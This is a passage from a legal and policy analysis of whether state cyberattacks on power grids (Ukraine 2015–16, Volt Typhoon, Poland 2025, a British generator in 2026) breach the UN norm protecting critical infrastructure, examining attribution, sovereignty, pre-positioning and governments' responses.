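It is less clear whether the blackouts broke international law. The ban on intervention covers only coercive acts, and no account of the blackouts mentions a demand on Ukraine. The grand jury described the wider campaign as an effort to "undermine, retaliate against, or otherwise destabilize" Ukraine and other targets. A state can do all of those things without trying to force a particular decision. Russia may have wanted the pressure to change Ukraine's foreign policy, but the grand jury did not allege this in the indictment.

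Ukraine has a stronger case under sovereignty among governments that treat it as a rule. The 2015 operation ruined equipment and left the companies without automated control for months, which would count against Russia under Norway's criteria even if the power was out for only a few hours. The 2016 blackout caused less lasting harm, but it came 11 days after another alleged operation by the same unit. According to the grand jury, the officers disabled systems at Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury while officials were preparing pension payments, and stopped about 150,000 transactions. That operation interfered more directly with the work of government than the blackout did. The United Kingdom had a harder legal argument, because its attorney general had denied in 2018 that sovereignty was a separate rule for cyber operations.

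### Were Russia and Ukraine at peace?

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to Computing's *UK blames Russia's GRU for cyber attacks targeting Georgia*, the cyberattacks of 2015 to 2017 coincided with a separatist military campaign in eastern Ukraine that Russia supported with arms, money and covert military assistance. In November 2016, a month before the second blackout, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court made a preliminary assessment that Russia and Ukraine had been in an international armed conflict since 2014. Russia denied that its forces were fighting in the east.

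Russia's own conduct could still fall under the law of international conflicts despite the involvement of separatists. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contras, a rebel army, and for mining Nicaraguan waters. In that judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the court applied the rules for internal conflicts to the fighting between the contras and the government, and the rules for international conflicts to the United States' own actions. On the same approach, a GRU operation against a Ukrainian power company would fall under the rules for international conflicts if it was part of the conflict.

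Whether the blackouts happened in peacetime is open to argument. One of the areas that lost power in 2015 was Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine, hundreds of kilometres from the front. But an operation far from the fighting can still be part of a war, and here one side's military intelligence service allegedly attacked the other side's infrastructure.

If the law of war did apply, Russia would have had to show that the substations were military objectives. Nothing in the indictment or the technical reports suggests that they were. Russia could still have argued that a temporary power cut is not an "attack" in the legal sense, although that argument would have been weaker for the 2015 operation, which ruined devices. The law of war is therefore unlikely to have made the blackouts lawful, and the peacetime rules would not automatically have stopped applying. In the Nicaragua case, the court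 found that laying mines in another state's waters is unlawful in peacetime, and that doing so without warning also breaches humanitarian principles.

The United States confined the norm to peacetime in 2016. A government that took this position and accepted the prosecutor's assessment could condemn the blackouts as violations of the law of war, but not of the norm. The United States and Britain did not address this problem in their accusations of 2020.

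### Who blamed Russia, and when

Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services shortly after the first blackout, according to SANS and E-ISAC. But the country's energy ministry said only that the hackers had used a Russian internet provider and did not hold the Russian government responsible, IBTimes UK reported in *Ukraine power outages caused by cyberattacks affected 225,000 customers, says US*. The American investigators wrote only of "external cyber-attackers". In June 2017 Dragos linked the second blackout to Sandworm with high confidence, but did not publicly name the state behind the group.

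No Western government publicly blamed Russia for the blackouts until February 2020, more than four years after the first. The UK government's statement that month, *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020), was mainly about Georgia. In it, Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab condemned attacks on Georgian websites and broadcasters, and a background note blamed the same GRU unit for both Ukrainian power cuts. In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned the unit for attacks including those on the grid, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions.

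The American grand jury returned its indictment on 15 October 2020, and the Justice Department announced it four days later. Britain repeated its finding that day, with a stated confidence of at least 95%, in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). CISA updated its old report in July 2021 to add an attribution to Russian state actors.

Britain had moved much faster over NotPetya, destructive software that the same unit allegedly released in June 2017, and blamed Russia within eight months. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. The evidence in that case may have been better, and governments probably had more reason to speak when the damage reached their own companies.

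The accusations over the blackouts made little reference to international law. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) lists domestic crimes, including conspiracy, computer hacking, wire fraud and identity theft. A criminal case can name individuals and describe what they allegedly did in unusual detail, but prosecutors do not have to identify an international obligation that Russia owed to Ukraine, and the charges remain accusations unless a court convicts. In February 2020 Raab urged Russia to become a partner "which respects international law" without specifying a rule. Britain had used stronger language in October 2018, 16 months before it blamed the GRU for the blackouts. In the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, it accused the GRU of a "flagrant violation of international law".

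None of these statements cites the infrastructure norm. *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, a speech by the American official who announced the indictment, comes closest. Demers said that NotPetya had impaired the ability of companies in transport and health "to provide services to the public", which is also the norm's closing phrase. He described the blackouts as attacks on civilian critical infrastructure that left people in the dark and cold in winter, but did not connect them to the 2015 report. He did give "norms of responsible nation state behavior" as a reason for recent American cases against hackers from China, Iran and North Korea.

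Not citing the norm was a missed opportunity. By 2020 it had existed for five years, and a blackout is close to the standard example of what it discourages. Citing it would also have required little legal argument, because a government can call conduct irresponsible without stating which legal rule it broke. Officials may have preferred to refer to norms in general, wanted to avoid the question of whether there was an armed conflict, or thought the citation would add nothing to a criminal charge.

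President Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the American charges as "rampant Russophobia" that had nothing to do with reality, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia Dismisses Hacking Allegations as ‘Russophobia’*. He also said that Russia and its special services "have never undertaken any cyberattacks" (Ren, 2020, *Kremlin slams Western cyberattack claims*).

### Whether a broken norm survives

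The two blackouts do not show that the infrastructure norm has failed, because states regularly break rules that everyone still regards as rules. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the ban on intervention was still customary law although states had often violated it. The court looked at how those states explained their conduct. It reasoned that if a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule". The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that studies and codifies international law, includes this passage in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018).

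The United States gave political reasons for its intervention in Nicaragua, but its only legal justification was collective self-defence, an accepted exception to the ban on force. It did not claim a new right to support rebels whose cause it favoured. The International Court of Justice said such a claim could have begun to change the law if other states had shared it. By invoking an existing exception, the United States in effect accepted the rule it was accused of breaking.

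Russia offered no such excuse for the blackouts. It did not say that the substations supplied the Ukrainian army, or that Ukraine had broken the law first. The first argument would have been especially awkward, because Russia would have had to admit a part in a war it denied fighting. The International Law Commission nevertheless treats denial much as the court treated an excuse. It says that violations need not prevent a rule from existing, particularly if the accused state denies them or expresses support for the rule. Russia has done both, expressing its support by joining the consensus that reaffirmed the UN norms in 2021, after the British and American accusations, and again in 2025.

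By this reasoning the norm is in fairly good health, but the reasoning was developed for customary law and applies imperfectly to a voluntary norm. The Commission says that a practice states feel free to follow or disregard does not create custom, and states call the UN norms voluntary. The Nicaraguan judgment therefore serves here as an analogy for distinguishing a state that evades a standard from one that rejects it.

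The opposing view is that a norm means little if states can break it without consequences. After Britain accused the GRU of cyber-attacks in 2018, Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt said that the agency acted without regard to international law or established norms and with "a feeling of impunity", according to Digital Watch's *UK and partners attribute series of cyber-attacks to Russia*. The blackouts fit that description, since nobody imposed a public penalty after the first and the second followed within a year. The eventual sanctions and charges covered a long list of operations, so it would be hard for any government to infer from them what the penalty for a blackout is.

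Silence also matters legally, because a customary rule depends partly on how other states react to a violation. CCDCOE's lawyers had this in mind when they doubted that a separate rule protecting infrastructure had emerged. The Commission warns that inaction counts as practice only if it is deliberate, and similar caution is sensible here because silence can have several causes. Between 2015 and 2020, some governments may have lacked enough evidence to accuse Russia, or may have had it but been unwilling to reveal how they got it. Others may have thought a few hours without power too minor to justify a confrontation. None of this amounts to accepting that states may switch off each other's electricity. Still, an intelligence service planning the next operation would notice the lack of a response and have little reason to care about its cause.

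Covert action is a difficulty for both views. The International Court of Justice's method requires a state to explain its conduct, and a state that conceals its role gives no explanation. The court also said that it could not ascribe to states legal views they had not advanced, so it is risky to treat Russia's secrecy as an admission that the blackouts were wrong. Russia had other reasons to hide its role, such as avoiding sanctions and protecting its access to other networks. Peskov's denial was too broad to show what Russia thinks of attacks on power grids in particular.

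Secrecy helps the norm in one way. According to the International Law Commission, a practice can help to create customary law only if other states know about it, so a government cannot establish a right to cause blackouts by causing them in secret and denying it afterwards. At most, it can show that the norm does not protect anyone, and the evidence from Ukraine supports that conclusion. The norm did not prevent either blackout, and other governments were slow to respond and did not invoke it when they did. Yet no state used the blackouts to claim that such operations were permissible. The norm would face a more serious challenge if a government openly took credit for cutting another country's power in peacetime and few others objected.

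## Access planted in power grids before any attack

The Russian officers accused of causing the December 2015 blackout had allegedly been preparing since late spring. If the three Ukrainian power companies had discovered the intrusion in November and shut the officers out, nobody would have lost electricity, and it is doubtful that Russia would have violated the infrastructure norm. Security officials use the term "pre-positioning" for gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so that it can be disrupted later. Since 2024, the United States has accused China of pre-positioning in American infrastructure, and in 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had done much the same in Russia's power grid.

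### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that entered infrastructure networks on the US mainland and in Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with large military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

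The US government was more definite by 7 February 2024, when CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. The US Department of Energy and the Australian Signals Directorate were among the agencies that co-authored it (CISA, 2024). According to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024), the agencies had confirmed intrusions in the communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater sectors. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* reports signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, which would put the first break-ins well before 2021.

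In the advisory, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the American agencies judged that the group's behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. A month later, in a fact sheet announced by CISA (2024), they said the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive activity in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Timothy Haugh, then head of the National Security Agency, said the aim was to ensure access, not to collect intelligence, according to SAN's *US identifies stealth Chinese cyber threat ‘prepositioning’ in critical infrastructure*. Formally, the judgement in the fact sheet was the American agencies' alone. Their allies signed the warning, but Canada's cyber centre thought the direct risk to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower.

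Access to a power company's office computers does not by itself give an intruder control of its circuit breakers, and CISA referred in March 2024 only to IT networks. Dragos, which has helped several victims investigate, found that the group moved closer to the equipment during 2025, interacting directly with devices connected to industrial control networks and stealing sensor and operating data. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos also linked the group to thefts of geographic data that would help an adversary plan precise attacks on electricity and water utilities. Rob Lee, the firm's chief executive, said that several of the largest electricity companies can now find and remove the intruders, but that some compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries will never be found.

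American efforts to disrupt the campaign have not ended it. After the FBI and the Justice Department broke up one of its covert networks in early 2024, the group relied more heavily on another, which the research team Black Lotus Labs described in October 2026. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including energy and water organisations, and warned that the count was incomplete. In *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

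None of these accounts describes a blackout. China has no history of cyberattacks that stop networks from working, according to *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Outsiders therefore have to infer the group's intentions from the networks it entered and the data it took.

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China denies involvement. In July 2024 its foreign ministry drew on a report by Chinese cybersecurity bodies that described Volt Typhoon as the subject of an American disinformation campaign, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop smearing China, contribute to cyberspace security* (2024). In 2025 the ministry told the UN working group that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware organisation.

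Chinese officials may have been less categorical in private. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) describes a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, based on accounts from unnamed current and former American officials. The US delegation reportedly said China did not understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, or how far the United States would view it as an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, then linked the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan, without saying that China was responsible. A former official described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

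The foreign ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, called the article "complete disinformation". He also accused the United States of cyberattacks on China's own critical infrastructure, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). Only one side has described what Wang said, and it did so anonymously, so the article is weak evidence that Beijing ordered the intrusions, though better evidence of how American officials understood them. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, the officials considered Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation. They thought Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spied on politicians' calls and messages through telecoms companies, resembled espionage that the United States also conducts.

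### The reported American access to Russia's grid

In June 2019 the New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code inside Russia's power grid. The officials described the operation as both a warning to Moscow and preparation for a conflict. President Donald Trump denied the story. But the National Security Council told the newspaper that it had no security concerns about the story's details, which suggests that some officials did not mind Russia reading them.

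Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) includes malware in Russia's grid among its examples of irresponsible pre-positioning. It does not name the state behind the malware, but says that state intended to disrupt the grid if certain conditions connected with election interference were met. On that description, the access was meant to deter Russia. The Americans in Geneva understood Wang to be describing Volt Typhoon in much the same way, as a deterrent related to Taiwan.

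The public evidence is stronger for Volt Typhoon, about which several governments and security companies have published findings, than for the US operation, where it consists mainly of statements by anonymous officials. If both accounts are accurate, though, it is hard to find a legal principle under which only one of the operations would be wrong.

### Whether hidden access breaches the norm

While the power stays on, dormant access causes neither damage nor impairment, the two effects the norm covers. A victim could argue that removing the intruder requires taking equipment out of service, which is an impairment. But an intruder who hopes to stay hidden does not intend that disruption. If the intruder later causes a blackout, the break-in becomes the first stage of a violation. Until then it is preparation, which the norm's text does not mention.

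The norm also applies only to operations that breach international law, and spying is not generally considered a breach. Interface notes that the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such, although particular methods may be unlawful. A state caught inside a foreign grid can therefore claim that it was only spying, and an intruder studying the grid can look the same from outside as one preparing to switch it off.

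Governments with a strict view of sovereignty can reject that defence. Lawfare reports that under Austria's 2024 position, industrial cyber espionage can violate sovereignty. If so, hidden access to a control system presumably can too. A government that shares the British view of sovereignty would need another legal basis for objecting.

Pre-positioning might breach the ban on threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice treated a stated readiness to use force as a prohibited threat if the force itself would be unlawful. Access that the victim has not discovered fits that description poorly, because an intruder who stays hidden has stated nothing. A threat to cut the power is also a threat of force only if cutting the power would be a use of force, which CCDCOE doubts where nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. The argument is stronger for a grid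 failure that would kill people or cripple the state. Interface suggests that pre-positioning might even amount to an armed attack, but it is difficult to see how access that has had no effect could reach the highest threshold in this area of law. The UN Charter's terms for the two thresholds are "use of force" and "armed attack", not "act of war", the phrase that American officials reportedly used in Geneva.

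The rule against intervention may fit the Geneva account better. The United States is entitled to decide for itself whether to defend Taiwan, and a warning that American cities could lose power if it did so would be an attempt to coerce that decision. The warning and the access would together amount to coercion, but China denies giving any warning. A tribunal could accept all of this and find a breach of international law without finding damage or impairment, so hidden access can be unlawful and still fall outside the norm.

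Some specialists want a separate standard for this reason. Interface treats pre-positioning for civilian disruption as a "red flag" that should prompt a firm response, and regards operations against electrical grid networks as inherently irresponsible. It also points out that criminals or other states may find and exploit the access, whatever the original intruder intended. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes that the United States refuse to tolerate access to systems that have no espionage value and could only be useful for harming civilians. Presence in such a system would be enough, without proof of intent.

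Vish's test has the advantage of avoiding arguments about what the intruder was planning, but few systems are likely to have no intelligence value at all. The operating data that Volt Typhoon took could help someone plan an attack or help an analyst work out how much electricity a naval base uses. Interface concedes that it is often impossible to tell whether disruption is the goal, and that the goal can change during an operation. Access to the controls, such as the ability to open breakers, is harder to explain as spying than the theft of files about them.

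The opposing view is that states have already settled on a more permissive rule. Peterson argues in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* that the working norms in cyberspace are whatever states can do without provoking an escalation, and that China established its presence in American networks on those terms. This plausibly describes how governments have behaved, since the United States has responded mainly by issuing warnings, disrupting hacking networks and protesting through diplomatic channels. But a government that protests has not accepted the conduct, even if it is unwilling to escalate.

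### What governments have called it

The American agencies and their allies have described Volt Typhoon chiefly as a threat. In their 2024 advisory and fact sheet, they advised infrastructure operators on protecting their networks but did not accuse China of violating the infrastructure norm. Australia told the UN working group that there is no justifiable reason for intrusions into systems such as industrial controls, according to a UN transcript. It wanted the group's final report to list pre-positioning among the threats. Canada raised a similar concern, Digital Watch reports, and China responded by accusing the United States of systematic attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

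These statements condemn pre-positioning without placing it under paragraph 13(f). It is unclear whether any government has called Volt Typhoon a breach of that paragraph. Vish invokes the norm against China, but also asks the United States to declare that holding infrastructure at risk in peacetime is destabilising in itself. That declaration would be unnecessary if the norm plainly covered hidden access.

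These governments may be cautious out of self-interest as well as because of the norm's wording. A state that calls hidden access a violation invites questions about its own operations, and Russia and China could cite the 2019 report. Leaving the line vague can also be useful. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* advises governments to balance strategic ambiguity against credible signalling when they decide which operations may count as a threat or use of force.

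In October 2019, four months after the New York Times article, the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations*, calling on governments, especially those with offensive cyber capabilities, to confirm publicly that they would respect the infrastructure norm. The foundation argued that political restraint mattered all the more because states were uncertain how international law applied to their operations.

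It is uncertain whether any government answered the call directly. States reaffirmed all eleven norms by consensus in 2021 and 2025, but ICT4Peace wanted each government to give an assurance about its own conduct. The value of such a pledge would also depend on its wording. A government could promise to follow paragraph 13(f) exactly and still keep its access to foreign grids. ICT4Peace described the norm more broadly, as a prohibition on "cyber interference with foreign critical infrastructure", and a promise in those words would be harder to reconcile with hidden access.

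### Why enforcement would depend on earlier access

Enforcing an AI treaty by cutting a violator's electricity could require pre-positioning. A government that wanted to stop a forbidden AI project within days of discovering it would not have time to find a way into the grid. In the Ukrainian case, about half a year allegedly passed between the first preparations and the blackout. The enforcing state would need access, and knowledge of which lines supplied the data centre, before it learned of a violation and probably before one occurred. Since it could not know in advance which country would cheat, it might want access to the grids of several countries that never would.

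The state could not justify the break-in as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong and none would have occurred yet. It would have to defend the access on other grounds, most likely as espionage, and China could defend Volt Typhoon the same way. If the state instead called Volt Typhoon a breach of the norm, it would be condemning its own preparations to enforce the treaty.

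Entering the AI developer's systems instead of the grid might not avoid the objection. Lawfare asks why unauthorised access to AI training infrastructure would not violate sovereignty if the same access to a chip manufacturer's infrastructure does.

The country whose grid was entered would also have no reliable way to tell treaty enforcement from preparation for war. When American officials faced hidden access to their own utilities, they assumed it was preparation for war. Treaty members could announce in advance that they held such access and would use it only against a violator, but this would prompt every grid operator to look for the intruders. The announcement would also state a readiness to act, which a threat of force requires and secret access lacks.

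## The attacks on Polish and British power producers

In the spring of 2025, an intruder began exploring the network of a large Polish heat and power plant. On 29 December, software designed to erase data started running on more than 100 of the plant's computers. The attackers also hit a smaller plant and at least 30 wind and solar farms that day. Eight months later, a newspaper blamed hackers linked to Iran for shutting down a small British power plant for four days. Neither government has reported that any customer lost heat or electricity, so the two cases test whether the infrastructure norm covers attacks that fail or whose effects don't reach customers.

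### What stopped in Poland and what kept running

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compared the attacks to arson and noted that they came during snowstorms and low temperatures. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that grid companies use to monitor and operate each site remotely. The farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating electricity. The investigators thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. But losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

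The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Its security software stopped the erasure, and a second attempt the same day also failed, but the attackers overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the intruder from the previous spring belonged to the same group, but thought the pattern of activity suggested it.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, became public only on 8 August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. Staff began restoring the equipment within about half an hour, while the attackers were still in the network, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December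 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. No customers lost heat or power.

The plant's managers at first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it already knew about the other attacks. If the attackers had hit only this plant, the stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake, and governments would have had no attack to judge under the norm.

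Politicians described the danger in stronger terms than the investigators did. In January, Poland's digital affairs minister said the country had narrowly avoided a blackout, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). The British government later said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's similar figure is for heat customers. Ministers may have had secret information, but the published evidence is stronger for a threat to heating than for a threat of a large blackout.

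### The FSB and the rival attributions

The security firms ESET and Dragos first attributed the attack to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group accused of the Ukrainian blackouts, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska disagreed, finding that the servers and routers the attackers used largely matched those of another group, which the technology company Cisco calls Static Tundra and The Record links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The erasing software had some similarities to Sandworm's earlier tools, but too few to identify its makers. CERT Polska left open whether Sandworm had taken any part.

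On 13 July 2026, six and a half months after the attack, Britain and the European Union blamed it on Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm. Western governments had taken more than four years to blame Russia for the first Ukrainian blackout.

The disagreement about which agency was responsible matters little under the norm, because the FSB and military intelligence are both organs of the Russian state, but it gives Russia a reason to question the evidence. President Vladimir Putin had dismissed European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks in June. The day after the announcement, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called such accusations "always baseless" and complained that Russia never hears any evidence, according to AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026).

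This complaint is only partly fair for the Polish attack. CERT Polska had published network addresses, samples of the software and the reasoning behind its attribution in January. But that evidence leads to a hacking group, and neither the British nor the EU statement explains how officials tied the group to Centre 16. The public can therefore check the technical evidence but has to trust governments on the link to Centre 16.

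### Whether a failed attempt counts

In July, before the turbine shutdown was public, the British government called the attack a failure. It did fail if the aim was to leave people without heat or power. But the attackers disabled controllers at the farms, which is a form of damage, and the 2021 guidance lists power generation as critical infrastructure. On the wider reading of paragraph 13(f), damage is enough even if the public loses no service, so the attackers violated the norm at the farms if they also broke international law. On the narrower reading, which requires harm to a public service, they did not violate it there, because electricity kept flowing.

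The attack on the large plant came closest to a pure failed attempt, although the attackers destroyed some data there. If the security software had stopped them completely, the norm would probably not apply, because its verbs, "damages" and "impairs", describe results. Paragraph 13(k), on computer emergency teams, refers to activity "to harm" their systems, which describes a purpose and covers an attempt more easily. The same experts wrote both paragraphs, so the difference in wording is evidence that the infrastructure norm does not cover attempts. However, the difference may be accidental, and the 2021 guidance does not discuss it.

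There is a good argument that the norm should cover attempts. The attackers at the large plant acted much as they would have if the security software had missed them, and a standard based only on results excuses a state because its victim had good defences. One objection is that attempts are hard to distinguish from spying, so a wider norm would bring in the whole dispute over pre-positioning. That objection is weak in the Polish case, where the intruders had launched software whose only use was destruction. States could extend the norm to the launch of such software without extending it to hidden access, but the present text covers neither.

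The norm's legal condition is easier to satisfy here than it was in Ukraine. Poland supported Ukraine but was not fighting Russia, so the attack could have breached only peacetime rules, and even a government that confines the norm to peacetime would have to apply it. The attack disabled controllers, and Norway's government treats such a loss of functionality as a possible violation of sovereignty. A claim of unlawful intervention would be weaker, because Russia is not known to have demanded anything from Poland. Britain again had the harder case to make because of its view of sovereignty.

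### What the allies cited and what they did

European governments referred to the UN norms more readily in July 2026 than Britain and the United States had in their accusations over the Ukrainian blackouts. In its statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU called on Russia and every other state to follow the UN framework "and its norms" and to respect international law, but did not specify what Russia had breached. NATO's members accused Russia of activities that "disregard agreed international norms", according to the text in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*.

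The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) called the Russian activity contrary to the principles of a framework "which Russia has endorsed". The endorsements of 2015, 2021 and 2025 make this argument possible. However, France complained mainly about espionage, which the infrastructure norm does not cover, and mentioned the Polish sabotage only in passing.

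Poland made the most direct accusation. In the Polish Government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), the foreign ministry described the EU's sanctions as a reaction to actions "violating international law as well as established norms". But the ministry was referring to Russian cyber operations in general, and did not mention the December attack or identify a rule. The UK Government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* called the attack "irresponsible" but did not refer to the UN norms or international law. None of these governments cited paragraph 13(f).

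Their main response was sanctions. The EU imposed asset freezes and travel bans on nine people and four entities, and Britain added 24 names to its own list. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (EEAS, 2026) says this was the first time the two had adopted cyber sanctions in parallel. France imposed further sanctions, according to The Record. *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (Ormiston, 2026) reports that the French foreign minister said he would summon the Russian ambassador. The United States and agencies from a dozen allied countries published an advisory on Centre 16's search for poorly protected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already alerted British utilities after the attack, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*. No government announced expulsions in the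 July statements.

The sanctions only loosely matched the accusation. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that the EU did not add Centre 16 itself to the list. The EU's targets included officers of military intelligence, a different agency from the one it blamed for the Polish attack. Britain also listed military intelligence officers, along with cybercriminals and staff of a pro-Kremlin media company, and identified none of them as members of Centre 16. The allies may not have known which officers were responsible. Even so, a Russian official could not tell from the lists what penalty had been imposed for attacking a heating plant.

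Sanctions also did not require the allies to prove that Russia had broken international law. Britain and the EU acted under their own sanctions laws, and a government can refuse entry to a foreign intelligence officer without such proof. Peskov called the measures illegal and said Russia had learned to get around them. The EU says they significantly increase the drawbacks of such operations. Neither offered evidence about how the FSB decides what to attack.

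### The British generator

The Telegraph first reported on 22 August 2026 that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July, according to *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant* (Muncaster, 2026).

The government did not confirm the length of the shutdown or the link to Iran, which were reported by the Telegraph. A spokesperson acknowledged "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system had never been at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny", according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). Officials did not explain whether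 the hackers stopped the generator or the operator switched it off to contain them. If the operator switched it off, the hackers may not have intended the outage, and the norm covers only intentional acts.

Officials have not named the plant or published its capacity. The Financial Times described it as a peaker plant, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Britain has dozens of these plants, and many burn gas and run for only a few hours a week, for example when there is little wind. A government source told the Telegraph that the site was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

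As of 24 August, the British government had not formally blamed Iran or anyone else. Even if the Telegraph was right, a hacker's affiliation with a government does not establish that the government ordered or knowingly supported the operation, which is necessary for a breach of the norm.

Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, reports that US agencies blamed Iran for attacks on American water utilities at about the same time, and that on 24 August the US Treasury sanctioned several Iranians over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Those sanctions concerned operations other than the attacks on the Polish and British power producers. Britain's public response was a briefing for energy company executives and further security advice.

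### Whether Britain was at peace with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran in February 2026. Britain refused to help with offensive operations but let American aircraft use British bases for operations it called defensive. In July, the month of the reported attack, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps declared that any base used for aggression against Iranian territory was a legitimate target. According to the Irish Times, Britain replied that it was "ready to defend itself".

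Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether lending the bases made Britain a party to the conflict. It involved Britain more closely than supplying weapons would have, as Poland did for Ukraine, because the aircraft took off from British bases. Iran could also point to the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third. But that argument assumes that the American operations were aggression, which Britain denies by calling them "defensive". The argument also concerns responsibility for starting or joining an unlawful use of force, not whether the law of war applied between Iran and Britain.

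If Britain was not a party to the conflict, the norm applied as it did in Poland. If it was, the norm would not apply on the American reading, and under the law of war the generator would have to be a military objective for the attack to be lawful. Iran's warning was about bases, and nothing published suggests that this plant supplied one, though its location is secret. The attack would therefore be difficult to call lawful on either view, but it is much less clear that it took place in peacetime than it is for the attack on Poland. TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* reports that, after the incident, the NCSC warned that the threat from states' offensive cyber operations, "including outside of conflict", had almost certainly increased. The NCSC did not say whether this attack took place outside of conflict.

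### When the grid covers the loss

The impairment part of the norm protects "the use and operation of critical infrastructure to provide services to the public". Read closely, this requires hackers to impair the use of the infrastructure, but not to interrupt the supply to people's homes. A generator that cannot run cannot be used to supply the public, even if other power stations replace its output. On that reading, both attacks fall under this part of the norm if the hackers stopped the Polish turbine and the British generator on purpose.

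The alternative is to ask whether the public received worse service, which it did not in either country. This reading excludes trivial incidents from the norm, but it has odd results. Stopping the only power station on a small island would violate the norm, while stopping an identical one in Britain would not, because Britain had paid for spare capacity. The first reading is better, although a peaker plant is a difficult case for it. Such a plant may have had no reason to run during those four days, in which case the grid lost only the assurance that the plant could run if needed.

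A better way to exclude trivial cases is to ask whether the facility was critical infrastructure. Each state decides that for itself, and Britain's own account weakens the case for calling this site critical. The government source told the Telegraph that the site was well below the size at which operators must legally report cyber activity, and the NCSC reportedly had no record of outages at regulated power stations. Britain could answer that hackers who can stop one small plant may be able to stop dozens. Envirotec reports that the government said in August it would review which electricity and gas operators its cyber rules should cover.

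The attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on the same day, along with two heating plants. No single farm mattered much, which raises a similar difficulty, but it makes more sense to judge a coordinated operation as a whole than site by site.

### How the two responses compare

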